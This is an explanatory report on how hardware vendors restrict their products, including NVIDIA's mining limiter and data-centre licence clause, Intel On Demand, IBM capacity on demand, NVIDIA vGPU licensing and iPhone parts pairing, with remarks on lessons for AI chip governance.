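NVIDIA's stated aim was to get cards to gamers, and in May 2021 it added "better prices" to that aim. It also had commercial reasons to keep miners away from gaming cards. Smith pointed out that mining cards sold for higher prices. They could also protect NVIDIA's later sales. When an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used gaming cards, which competed with new ones. A used mining card without a display output can't compete with new gaming cards. Peddie expected the mining cards and the limit to "inoculate" NVIDIA against another such crash.

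NVIDIA's earlier conduct makes a commercial motive for the limit more plausible. In May 2022 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), announced its finding that NVIDIA had failed to tell investors, in its accounts for two quarters of its 2018 financial year, that mining was driving a significant part of the growth in its gaming revenue. NVIDIA paid a $5.5 million penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, as quoted in ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*, senior managers had wanted "to capture the cryptomining demand" while protecting the gaming business.

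The two explanations are compatible, since NVIDIA promised to sell more cards to gamers and doing so also protected it from a glut. Protecting the gaming business looks like a stronger commercial motive than earning money from mining cards. Gaming brought in $12.5 billion in the 2022 financial year, more than twenty times as much as the mining cards. Resellers were taking most of the extra money that miners paid, so turning miners away cost NVIDIA less than the street prices suggest. AMD, its main rival in graphics cards, had much the same opportunity but set no limit. According to Peddie, AMD saw miners as customers too.

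### Did gamers get cheaper cards?

The RTX 3060 had the limit from its first day on sale, so its price is a reasonable first test of the limit. In May 2021, Thacker (2021) found the card on Amazon's British site for £800 to £1,000, against a list price of £299. The mistakenly released driver had been available for two months by then, which may have kept some miners interested. But miners would have had a reason to buy the card even if the limit had worked, because a limited card would still have earned roughly half as much as an unlimited one.

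Card prices then fell, but apparently not because of the limiter. TechPowerUp (2021) reported eBay data showing that the average card price per million hashes a second dropped from $26 to $20 between mid-May and mid-June. The price of the RTX 3090, which NVIDIA never limited, fell by 32%. Ethereum's price had dropped by about a third from its May peak, which explains why both limited and unlimited cards fell in price better than the limiter does.

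The limit may still have helped more cards reach gamers, even at high prices. In August 2021 TechSpot noticed more shipments of RTX 3060 Ti cards with the limit, including some cheaper batches. In September it found that mining profits had fallen further on limited cards than on others, which should have made miners less willing to outbid gamers for them. NVIDIA couldn't measure the effect, and said in its financial reports that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. NiceHash, which makes its money from miners, claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", according to *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*.

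Cards became affordable again in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* described popular mining cards falling from "unsustainable highs" to fairly reasonable prices before Ethereum mining ended. TechPowerUp attributed the drop to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining, and said the limiter had not helped. The price data support that judgement, though they can't rule out a modest benefit to gamers in the second half of 2021.

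### A guess and a signature

The limiter inferred whether an owner was mining from the behaviour of the program the card was running, and miners changed that behaviour by rewriting their software or switching coins. NVIDIA could have made the limiter slow more kinds of program, but it would then have risked slowing customers who weren't mining. Although NVIDIA had targeted about the easiest program to recognise, NiceHash recovered 70% of full speed within months of the revised cards' release.

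Some researchers in AI governance treat such measurements openly as matters of probability. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) includes a test of whether a GPU is working at a required speed. The verifier sends it *n* puzzles of the trial-and-error kind used in mining, adds up the time it takes to solve them, and accepts the GPU if the total is no more than

χ²(2*n*, 1 − α) / (2*λ*) + *n* *t*₀.

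Here *λ* is the required number of solutions per second, *t*₀ is the delay in communicating with the GPU, and α is the risk the verifier will accept of wrongly failing a GPU that only just meets the requirement. The χ² term, taken from a standard statistical table, allows for luck in guessing. With 20 puzzles, a required rate of one solution a second, α at 5% and no delay, the cut-off is 27.9 seconds. A GPU at exactly the required speed takes 20 seconds on average and fails one time in twenty. A GPU at half that speed still passes about 7% of the time, but sending more puzzles makes this less likely.

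In this test the verifier chooses the task. NVIDIA's limiter had to identify a program that somebody else had written and could rewrite, which is harder. A chip governance feature that had to recognise large AI training runs would have the same difficulty, and the people trying to evade it could have far more money at stake than a miner with a few gaming cards.

NVIDIA approved driver 470.05 by mistake. The signature check worked as designed, since the file did come from NVIDIA, but a signature can't show that the signer meant to approve the file. Requiring a minimum driver version helped only on newly made cards. An expiry date on every driver would have contained the mistake on cards already sold, but every owner, including those who never mined, would then have needed a new driver from NVIDIA from time to time to keep using the card. The operating licence that CNAS proposes for AI chips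 would make their owners dependent in the same way.

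## Can a driver licence keep gaming GPUs out of data centres?

In late 2017, about three years before the mining limit, NVIDIA tried to keep its consumer cards out of data centres with a licence term rather than detection code. Many organisations were using these cards for machine learning and other heavy computation. NVIDIA added a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment" to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers. The clause did not license the drivers for use in data centres, except for "blockchain processing", which mainly meant mining cryptocurrency.

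The exact date NVIDIA added the clause is unclear. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet told customers that NVIDIA had revised the terms on 30 November 2017. But The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) found a cached copy of the licence, dated 31 December, without the clause. NVIDIA may have updated some web pages before others.

### Heat, racks and an exception for miners

For years, NVIDIA's gaming and server cards had differed mainly in floating-point performance, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018). The server cards were much faster at double-precision arithmetic, which keeps more digits in each calculation. NVIDIA's Tesla V100 server card could do about 7 trillion such operations a second, compared with 0.355 trillion for the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gaming card. Some scientific simulations need that precision, but deep learning generally doesn't.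 The V100 was also faster at less precise arithmetic, but it cost more than $9,000, compared with $699 for the gaming card. Slow double-precision arithmetic therefore no longer kept deep-learning users, an important group of data-centre buyers, away from gaming cards.

NVIDIA gave a different reason for the clause. It told The Register that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centres, where machines run around the clock in stacked racks. Tesla cards, it said, came with business support, guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty for such work. These differences are real, and one commenter on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* complained of gaming cards that hung at random after eight hours of constant use.

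But a company worried about overheating could simply exclude data centres from its warranty. An IT specialist at a medical research facility made this point to The Register and called the licence change "frankly disgusting". The blockchain exception also fits badly with NVIDIA's explanation, because mining cards run around the clock too. It makes more sense as market segmentation. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggested that NVIDIA regarded cryptocurrency as a bubble and was happy to take the short-term sales, but had a long-term interest in selling expensive chips for AI. Another Slashdot commenter noted that miners preferred AMD's cards. If so, a ban on mining would have sent customers to a rival, while AI developers who had written programs for NVIDIA's CUDA platform could not switch so easily.

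NVIDIA softened the rule for universities. Data Center Dynamics quoted the company as saying it did not intend to prohibit research uses "that do not operate at data center scale".

### The letter to Sakura

In April 2017 Sakura Internet (2017) announced that it would rent out four-GPU servers for deep learning to students, researchers and start-ups, among others, from 267 yen an hour. The cheapest models used Titan X cards. Sakura offered Tesla cards as a more precise and reliable option, so customers could choose between the two classes on price.

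That December, NVIDIA sent Sakura a written notice. According to a rough machine translation, published by TechPowerUp, of what Sakura then told its customers, NVIDIA claimed that downloading the GeForce driver onto the Titan X servers infringed its copyright, specifically its right to control copying, and urged Sakura to stop offering them. Sakura consulted experts and temporarily stopped taking new orders for those servers, but continued to offer the Tesla ones.

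NVIDIA got this result without going to court. Sakura did not concede NVIDIA's copyright claim, and said the suspension was meant to spare its customers inconvenience. A hosting company has to promise customers that its service will continue, so even a doubtful legal threat can be enough to make it withdraw a product.

### What the current licence forbids

NVIDIA still has an older GeForce licence on its website that includes the blockchain exception. The table compares it with the driver licence NVIDIA issued in February 2025.

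| | Older GeForce licence | Licence of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a data centre | forbidden | forbidden (clause 2.8) |
| Blockchain work in a data centre | allowed | no exception |
| Definition of "datacenter" | none | none |
| Commercial hosting | forbidden | forbidden unless expressly granted (clause 2.7) |
| Bypassing technical limits | not mentioned | forbidden (clause 2.6) |
| Customer sues NVIDIA | NVIDIA may suspend or end the licence | licence ends automatically if the case concerns the software |

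The blockchain exception therefore no longer exists, so a mining company now has no more permission to run GeForce cards in a data centre than an AI company does.

Neither licence defines a data centre. In 2018 a spokesperson told The Register that data centres were typically larger deployments, often in racks of many servers, "that provide access to always-on GPUs to many users". Lambda, which sells GPU servers, guessed in *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* that a small rack in an office would not count but a warehouse full of servers would. A Slashdot reader asked about cases in between, such as fifty desktop computers stacked in one room.

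The hosting clause avoids this difficulty, because a company that rents GPUs to the public is providing a commercial hosting service whether or not its building counts as a data centre. The clause also isn't limited to gaming cards. Read literally, it would require a cloud company to get separate permission to rent out NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs with this driver.

A host that installs the GeForce driver for a tenant breaks the licence, and leaving the tenant to install it wouldn't solve the problem. Clause 2.8 licenses the driver only for cards "you own", and the tenant doesn't own the card, so the tenant would break the licence instead.

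### Why the rule is in the driver licence

NVIDIA could not easily attach a ban on data-centre use to the card itself. Under the US doctrine of patent exhaustion, a patent owner that sells a product can no longer use patent law to control it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine broadly in May 2017, six months before the data-centre clause appeared.

The case, *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), concerned toner cartridges. The printer maker Lexmark sold some at a discount on condition that the buyer use them only once and not pass them on. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for patent infringement. The Court held that the sale had exhausted Lexmark's patent rights in the cartridges, whatever conditions Lexmark had attached. By seven to one, it held that the same applied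 to cartridges first sold abroad. Any rights Lexmark still had were "a matter of the contracts with its purchasers" (quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone). According to the majority, the different prices a seller can charge in different markets have no bearing on exhaustion (Association of Research Libraries, 2017).

Lexmark's scheme also segmented the market, by offering a discount to customers who accepted a restriction. A GeForce card with "not for data centres" printed on the box would be in much the same legal position. NVIDIA could not bring a patent case against a data centre that bought one. It could try to rely on a contract, but most buyers get their cards from shops or card makers and have no contract of sale with NVIDIA, and a company that bought the card second-hand would be even further removed. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*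 (2017) warned that restricting later buyers by contract may run into practical limits.

A driver licence largely avoids this problem, because NVIDIA sells the card but only licenses the driver. Each new owner needs the driver to get much use out of the card, and NVIDIA can ask each of them to accept its terms.

### Could NVIDIA enforce it?

To win a contract case against a data centre, NVIDIA would have to show that the operator accepted the licence. Under the older licence, downloading or using the software counts as acceptance. American courts have often enforced terms of this kind, though not always. The operator's best argument would be that its driver predates the clause. NVIDIA told the broadcaster CNBC, in a statement that Slashdot quotes, that "those who don't download new drivers won't be held to the new terms". An owner in 2017 could therefore have kept an older driver, but it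 would have missed later security fixes and would not have worked with the next generation of cards. A company buying an RTX 5090 today has no driver from before the clause that it could use instead.

NVIDIA would also have to show that the user breached the licence by running the driver in a data centre. A commercial cloud would struggle to argue that its server halls are not data centres, but a university with two racks in a basement would have a much better case. Courts tend to read an ambiguous term in a standard contract against the company that wrote it, and NVIDIA's own public statements would support the university.

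The vendor would also have difficulty proving a loss. With the prices in the earlier worked example, a data centre that used a $550 card instead of a $1,750 one would cost the vendor $1,200 in profit. But the vendor would have to show that the customer would otherwise have bought the expensive card, rather than a rival's card or nothing. A copyright claim like the one NVIDIA made against Sakura is more threatening, since a court could order the customer to stop using the software. But American courts have held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only for some kinds of term.

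The rest of the licence favours NVIDIA. It limits the company's total liability to five dollars. It sends most disputes to individual arbitration in California unless the customer opts out within 30 days, though either side may still ask a court to protect its intellectual property.

German law gives customers more grounds for a challenge. Section 307 of the civil code invalidates standard terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, and it requires terms to be clear. A related rule restricts a company's right to change what it has promised. In *Verbandsklage gegen AGB* (2023), a Munich regional court (LG München I) applied that rule to a sports streaming service and held that subscribers could expect the provider not to change the contract so much that it no longer included any sport. A graphics card owner could make a similar argument against a licence that takes away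 a use after the sale. But the comparison is loose, because NVIDIA let owners keep the old terms with the old driver, and German law protects consumers more fully than businesses.

NVIDIA could reply that the clause merely describes what it is licensing. German courts generally don't review a contract's core subject for fairness, but they still require clarity, and the clause could fail that test because "datacenter" is undefined. Under NVIDIA's licence, any invalid clause is to be enforced as far as the law allows, but German courts usually refuse to do this for standard terms and strike out the whole clause. A German data centre might never get to make these arguments, though, because the licence is governed by Delaware law, and EU rules generally respect such a choice in international contracts between businesses.

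An owner could in principle avoid the licence by using an open-source driver. The clause covers NVIDIA's GeForce software, so an owner who uses Nouveau, an independent driver that depends on NVIDIA's signed firmware, doesn't need permission under that software's licence to put the card in a data centre. But Nouveau doesn't run CUDA, which most AI software for these cards needs. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its own driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but the CUDA part remains closed.

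### Nine years of little enforcement

The notice to Sakura is the only publicly documented warning under the clause, and there appears to be no reported lawsuit. *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a discussion among users of translation software, includes a report that the French host OVH was "studying the question". An anonymous Slashdot commenter claimed that NVIDIA had stopped suppliers from selling ready-made clusters of GeForce cards some years earlier. If so, some of the effect that people credit to the licence came from NVIDIA's influence over its suppliers.

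The lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that NVIDIA has ignored the clause. In 2018 it said it would work with each unlicensed user to understand their reasons, and it told anyone in doubt to contact its enterprise sales team. Talks that end with the customer buying Tesla cards leave no public record, and arbitration usually doesn't either.

Still, some companies break the rule openly. Cloudzy's *ディープラーニング GPU サーバー* advertises servers with RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 cards for training AI models, alongside NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPU. The page has no date, but the RTX 5090 came out in January 2025. StarryDNS's *Powerful GPU Servers* offers a machine with two RTX 3060 cards for $329 a month in Osaka, where Sakura has its head office. These companies might have private agreements with NVIDIA, but there is no sign of this in their advertisements.

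Evidence of larger-scale use is weaker. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (September 2026) reported that companies were putting large numbers of the cards into AI servers. Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, repeated reports of people buying the cards by the pallet, but warned that the photographs behind the story might be AI-generated.

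The clause may have had more effect on large companies, which have lawyers and need NVIDIA's goodwill to get scarce chips. But they also want data-centre GPUs for their extra memory and fast links, so their purchases don't show how much the licence matters. Small hosts have less to lose and are harder to find. Under the licence, NVIDIA does not waive a term by failing to enforce it, so a company that has rented out GeForce cards for years could still receive a letter like Sakura's.

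A rule about where a card may run is hard to enforce when the vendor doesn't know where the card is. The driver evidently doesn't stop working in a rented server, and shops don't normally ask customers about their plans. But WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026) reported in October that an American retailer was asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification, a signed promise not to export the card and the place where they would use it. The purpose is export control, and there is no sign that the retailer passes the answers to NVIDIA. However, NVIDIA would also need to know the place of use to enforce its data-centre clause.

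### Limits inside the driver

NVIDIA has also used the driver itself to make gaming cards less useful in servers. The driver blocked the cards from working normally in virtual machines, which hosting companies use to divide a computer among customers. A Slashdot commenter described adding an NVIDIA card to a virtual machine and getting an unexplained "Code 43" error because the driver had detected the virtual machine. Owners found that hiding the signs of the virtual machine could make the card work, though this commenter tried it without success. NVIDIA called the behaviour a bug that it would not fix, but in 2021 it began to support the use of a whole GeForce card in a Windows virtual machine.

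Another limit affects machines with several GPUs. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and the fastest way to do this over a computer's ordinary internal connections is for one GPU to write directly into another's memory. NVIDIA's driver does not allow this on the RTX 4090, so the data has to pass through the computer's main memory, which is slower. Games hardly ever need such transfers, so gamers lose almost nothing.

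In April 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp, founded by the programmer George Hotz, published a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver code that enabled direct transfers on the RTX 4090, so the hardware was evidently capable of them. It is less clear whether NVIDIA's licence allows such a change. The licence lets users modify any part of the driver that NVIDIA supplies as source code, but clause 2.6 forbids them to bypass any technical limitation in the software. If an owner edits the open code to remove a limit, both the owner and NVIDIA can therefore cite the licence in their favour.

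### The CUDA clause keeps customers from leaving

A term in the licence for NVIDIA's CUDA programming tools has a different commercial purpose. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) bars developers from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the tools' output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Developers normally give customers compiled code, which a machine can run but people can't easily read. A translation layer is software that lets this code run unchanged on another company's chip.

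According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), NVIDIA has had this clause online since 2021 and later added it to the files that come with the tools. Few people noticed it until a software engineer pointed it out in 2024. The article suggested that the clause was aimed at ZLUDA, a translation layer for AMD and Intel chips, and at Chinese makers that claimed their GPUs could run CUDA code.

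The clause serves lock-in rather than market segmentation, because it keeps the cost of switching high. If a translation layer cut the $400 switching cost in the earlier example to $100, the vendor could add only about $100 in charges, even if no customer switched.

Its wording is narrower than the headlines suggested. It forbids taking compiled programs apart to translate them, and one reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out that it doesn't expressly stop anyone from using a translator someone else has made. EU law may weaken it further. The software directive allows decompilation, under certain conditions, where it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with others, and contract terms can't remove that right. Whether a translation layer meets those conditions is untested.

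ZLUDA has struggled anyway. AMD stopped funding its development and in 2024 asked the developer, Andrzej Janik, to take the code down. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* suggested that NVIDIA's clause could have caused AMD legal trouble, though this is a guess about AMD's motives. Janik rebuilt the project with other backing, but Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reported that it had lost its commercial funding again and was once more a hobby.

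A company can still recompile its programs for another chip, using tools that AMD and Intel provide. TechInsights (2026) described start-ups working on better compilers to loosen what it called CUDA's "durable lock-in". However, recompiling requires the source code. A company that wrote its own AI software has that code, but one that bought a finished program has to wait for the program's maker to recompile it.

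## Why did Intel's paid feature unlocks fail when similar schemes survive?

NVIDIA used its mining limit and its data-centre clause to steer buyers towards other products. A vendor can also ship hardware with a capability switched off and later sell the owner a code that turns it on. Intel tried this twice, with home computers in 2010 and server processors in 2023, and gave up both times. IBM and NVIDIA have sold comparable unlocks for years.

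### A $50 card for a $99 chip

The Intel Upgrade Service began in September 2010 with the Pentium G6951, a processor almost identical to the ordinary Pentium G6950. Intel had switched off 1 MB of the G6951's 4 MB of cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets a two-core processor work on four tasks at once. The chip cost $99, and a $50 card unlocked both features, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features* (2010).

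The owner installed a program from Intel and typed in the card's scratch-off code, which Intel's server checked. WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* explains that the unlock was tied to the motherboard, not the processor. An owner whose motherboard failed therefore lost the upgrade and had to ask for a new code.

Intel first tried the paid upgrades with a few PC makers in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain. The Register's *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (2010) observed that the angriest critics were the people least likely to buy such a PC, and argued that Intel did nothing wrong as long as it had not promised the higher performance. But it also suggested that a careful shopper could get a PC with Hyper-Threading for less than $50 extra. WikiChip cites an estimate that a Core i3, the next processor up, cost $15 more, apparently than the Pentium without the upgrade. As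 with Intel's 487SX two decades earlier, adding the capability later cost more than buying it at the start. The offer made most sense for someone who had not chosen the processor, such as the owner of a second-hand PC.

In 2011 Intel added five more models, where the code also raised the clock speed, for example from 3.1 to 3.6 GHz on the Core i3-2102. Engadget's *The Intel Upgrade Service* mocked Intel for "once again charging you $50 to do stuff your CPU already does". Intel ended the service in 2013, and it is unclear how many cards it sold.

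### Accelerators that shipped switched off

Intel aimed its second attempt at businesses. In February 2022, Box submitted Linux code for a "post manufacturing mechanism for activating additional silicon features" (*Intel Software Defined Silicon*, 2022). Intel renamed the scheme Intel On Demand and launched it in January 2023 with its 4th-generation Xeon server processors. Intel said upgrades were available on most models of that generation, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023).

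Most of the locked features were accelerators, circuits that do one kind of task so that the processor's general-purpose cores don't have to.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | encrypts and compresses data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | manages queues of work for the cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | moves data between memory, storage and network |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | speeds up database queries |
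| Software Guard Extensions, 512 GB | isolates programs and data in encrypted memory |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (5th generation only) | combines several drives into one storage system |

Intel had previously built QuickAssist into only a few processors, according to Fischer's *Intel On Demand*. The licence therefore partly replaced an older kind of market segmentation, in which customers chose between models. Customers could also still pay more upfront for a processor with every feature enabled.

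Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, the customer paid once, either when ordering the server or later. Under the consumption model, the customer paid based on usage, through a hardware supplier such as HPE or Lenovo. Intel argued that usage-based payment let businesses move spending from their capital budget to their operating budget.

### How a Xeon accepted a licence

Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes how a company could unlock QuickAssist on a Lenovo server it already owned. The company ordered the upgrade and received an authorisation code by email. An administrator looked up the processor's Protected Processor Inventory Number, which identifies the individual chip, and entered it on Lenovo's licensing website with the code and the server's serial number. The website generated an activation key file for that processor. The administrator loaded the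 file onto the server, then switched the power off and on.

The Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs-driver-intel_sdsi* (2022) describes how the processor checked the file. Software wrote a key certificate, then the licence itself (a "capability activation payload"), into a small memory that keeps its contents without power. The hardware used the certificate to authenticate the licence. If the licence passed, the processor changed its configuration, and the feature became fully active after the restart.

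Each licence included the inventory number of its processor, so a customer couldn't copy one licence to other chips. Lenovo's manual lists an error message for a key with the wrong number. According to Intel's documentation (2022), the hardware also limited the number of failed attempts between restarts, which would slow anyone trying to guess a valid licence.

For customers who paid by use, the processor kept a running count for each paid feature, by default in seconds, and recorded its own total powered-on time. Software could read these counts and the list of installed licences. The processor could also sign a fingerprint of each record, a form of attestation that meant a supplier didn't have to take the customer's word for how much it had used.

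### Repairs and resale

A licence tied to one chip has to be transferred when that chip breaks. Intel gave each licence its own identifier so that it could "potentially migrate" between processors. Lenovo's customers had to note the faulty processor's inventory number before removing it, enter the old and new numbers on Lenovo's website, choose the features to transfer and download a new key. They could therefore keep the features they had paid for, but only while the website continued to issue keys.

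Lenovo's manual has no procedure for resale, but the processor itself stored a one-time licence, so the unlocked feature would presumably pass to the chip's next owner. The buyer of a used Xeon without a licence is worse off, because its accelerators are locked and Intel has abandoned the scheme for unlocking them.

### What is known about the end

TechSpot's *Intel has abandoned controversial demand processor technology* reports that Intel made the scheme's public repository read-only on 10 November 2025 and removed many of the related pages from its website. Killian confirmed in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the next generation, Xeon 6, lacks On Demand.

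The feature's absence from Xeon 6 is stronger evidence than the archiving, which got the headlines. Intel launched that generation in 2024, so it had dropped the feature from new products more than a year before anyone noticed the archived repository. The repository held documentation, although Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* described it as containing the software the scheme needed. The driver is part of Linux, so archiving the repository would not have stopped existing licences from working.

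Intel's reasons are not public. Killian thought the scheme's unpopularity was the likely cause. Tom's Hardware pointed to complaints that customers were paying twice for circuits they already had, but said it was unclear whether On Demand had ever taken off. TechSpot suggested Intel was now more interested in making money from AI accelerators. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has published sales figures that would test them.

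### IBM sells mainframe capacity by the day

IBM builds spare processors into its mainframes, the large computers on which banks and governments run critical systems, and charges customers to turn them on. According to IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025), customers now order, download and install a digital record, and the machine gains processors or memory without stopping work. They can choose a permanent upgrade or a temporary one, for example to cover a seasonal peak or replace capacity lost in an emergency.

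This business is more than twenty years old. IBM monitored temporary capacity on the zSeries 890, a 2004 mainframe, through the server's connection to the company, according to a brochure reproduced by ManualsOnline. IBM kept billing until the customer returned the machine to its original state. A customer disposing of the server also had to remove the feature that allowed temporary upgrades, so the next owner would have needed a new arrangement with IBM.

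Mainframe customers can save money by leaving processors off. Under one type of contract described in IBM's guide to its z13s mainframe, the monthly software bill depends on the highest capacity the customer enabled that month, even if some of it went unused. A customer with twenty active processors and work for ten would pay for software on all twenty. Customers pay for emergency backup capacity in advance, and it adds no IBM software charges, according to IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012).

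An example in the 2025 guide shows a larger saving. A company has three mainframes at its main data centre in Albany and three at a backup in Buffalo. It owns 6,759 units of capacity in Albany and 834 in Buffalo, or 7,593 in total. If a storm threatens Albany, the company can activate the spare processors in Buffalo, move its work there and switch off the same amount in Albany within 24 hours. Keeping full capacity permanently active at both sites would require it to own 13,518 units, so the lock reduces the capacity it has to own by 44%.

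However, IBM sets both prices in this comparison. The spare processors are already in Buffalo, and leaving them off saves the customer money only because IBM charges for turning them on. The customer still benefits compared with IBM's other offers, but a competitor that sold the same hardware unlocked might offer a better deal.

### NVIDIA's licences run down

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, so a company's employees can share an expensive card. The *GRID Licensing User Guide* described an early version of the software's licensing in 2015, and NVIDIA was still updating its licensing documentation in November 2026.

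A virtual machine gets a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. If it can't get one, it slows down in stages, like the GPU without a workstation licence in the earlier example. The table compares those stages, from NVIDIA's client guide, with the stages for AI and other computing, from NVIDIA's *Licensing*.

| Time without a licence | Graphics products | AI and other computing |
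|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | full capability | full capability |
| After 20 minutes | 15 frames a second, slower CUDA programs | computing slows to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | 3 frames a second, CUDA stops, some programs fail to start | still at an idle level |

The computing licence is the harsher of the two, since it leaves almost nothing after 20 minutes. But a virtual machine that already has a licence and loses contact with the server keeps its full speed for seven days by default.

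The enforcement is far from complete. The clock starts when the virtual machine starts, so a restart should give an unlicensed user another 20 minutes. In the forum discussion *Throttled Performance After Set Amount of Time* (2024), a user reported that virtual machines slowed down on schedule and stayed slow until a restart. One product requires a licence for each simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one, and the rest are enforced only by contract. These gaps matter little to NVIDIA if its main customers are companies, which can't restart their employees' computers three times an hour and have reason to fear an audit.

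### Why two schemes lasted

Advance notice of the locks doesn't explain the difference well. Intel's public product database listed which Xeons supported On Demand and which upgrades each could take, so a business could find out before buying. NVIDIA and IBM publish their rules too. Someone who bought a Pentium PC in a shop in 2010 may not have understood the offer, but that can't explain why a scheme for professional server buyers also failed.

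Customers' bargaining power is only a slightly more convincing explanation. The big cloud companies buy Xeons in huge numbers and could have pressed Intel to include the accelerators, though there is no public evidence that they did. But IBM's customers are also large organisations with experienced negotiators, and they still pay for capacity on demand. Intel's first scheme, in 2010, also failed, even though it was aimed at home users who had no power to negotiate.

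The outcomes in all four cases fit how easily customers could switch to a rival. AMD sells server processors that run the same programs as Intel's, and a PC buyer in 2010 could choose AMD or a better Intel chip. A bank whose software runs on IBM's mainframe operating system has no comparable alternative and would have to rewrite or move its programs to leave. A company that has built its virtual desktops or AI software around NVIDIA's drivers and CUDA also faces high switching costs.

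But even without a rival to switch to, Intel's customers had much less reason to pay than IBM's or NVIDIA's. A Xeon without On Demand still ran ordinary programs at full speed, and its cores could do encryption and compression, only less efficiently. The accelerators were also useful only to customers whose software supported them. IBM withholds general-purpose capacity, which a busy customer can use immediately, and NVIDIA's check takes away nearly everything the GPU is for.

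Saving buyers money helps explain IBM's success, but a scheme can survive without doing so. Intel's Pentium upgrade was a poor deal compared with buying a better chip. On Demand's prices aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a good deal. NVIDIA's customers save money by sharing a GPU, but the licence fee reduces that saving. NVIDIA's scheme has lasted anyway, probably because customers who want to share its GPUs have few other choices.

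Four schemes, two of them Intel's, are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Still, the evidence suggests that customers will sometimes pay to unlock hardware they own. They seem to refuse when they can manage without the locked feature or buy it elsewhere on better terms.

### The chip-specific licence already exists

On Demand's commercial failure is little evidence that its engineering was flawed. Intel shipped processors that could check a signed licence made for a specific chip, switch on a function and record its use. It offered this on most models of a mainstream server generation. The operating licence that CNAS proposes for AI chips needs much the same check.

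A chip that refused to work without a current licence would combine Intel's hardware check with NVIDIA's frequent licence renewal. Intel's one-time licences added a feature permanently, and the processor worked without them. NVIDIA's vGPU licences expire, and a sample status report in its documentation shows one due to run out the next day, but the driver enforces the limit.

Combining them would take some redesign. The memory that holds Intel's licences can be updated only a limited number of times, and the processor reports when 50%, 75% and 90% of those updates have been used. Each new licence also requires a restart. These limits hardly matter to a customer who buys one or two upgrades in a server's lifetime, but a large AI cluster that had to renew every chip's licence monthly would need more durable storage and a way to renew without interrupting its work.

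## How does parts pairing control repair, and what have the laws against it changed?

Intel made each On Demand licence for one processor, so a customer whose Xeon failed needed a new key before the replacement could do the same work. With parts pairing, ordinary repairs also depend on the manufacturer, which ties a component to one device by serial number and must approve a replacement before it works fully. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the ‘Right to Repair’ Landscape in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, says the practice serves many legitimate functions but can keep an otherwise compatible part from working.

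### Replacing an iPhone screen

Suppose the owner of an iPhone 13 broke its screen in 2023 and took the phone to an independent shop. A technician there replaced the broken screen with a genuine Apple one salvaged from another iPhone 13 with a dead main board.

When the phone started, it compared the serial number stored in the screen's electronics with the one Apple had recorded for that phone, and the two didn't match. The picture and touch controls still worked, but the phone displayed a message that it could not verify the screen as genuine. It also switched off True Tone, which adjusts the screen's colours to the light in the room. True Tone relies on calibration data, factory measurements that correct for small differences between panels.

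Apple's own procedure avoided these problems. The repairer ordered a new screen from Apple for that specific phone, fitted it and ran System Configuration. The phone then connected to Apple's server, which checked the part and completed the calibration. The server rejected the salvaged screen, even though Apple had made it. Some shops used a small device to copy the old screen's data onto the replacement.

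When the iPhone 13 came out in 2021, installing an unapproved screen could make colours less accurate and also disabled Face ID, the facial recognition that unlocks the phone, although the Face ID sensors are not in the screen. Technicians could keep Face ID working only by moving a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one under a microscope. After complaints, Apple removed this restriction with a software update, so the hardware had evidently never required it.

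### Which parts justify a check?

In February 2024 an Apple security specialist, John Perry, told Oregon legislators that a ban on parts pairing would force manufacturers to accept "parts of unknown origin" and put customers' security, safety and privacy at risk. Repairers reply that pairing also blocks genuine second-hand parts, whose origin Apple knows, and that alarming messages drive customers to Apple's own repair network. Each side's argument is stronger for some components than for others.

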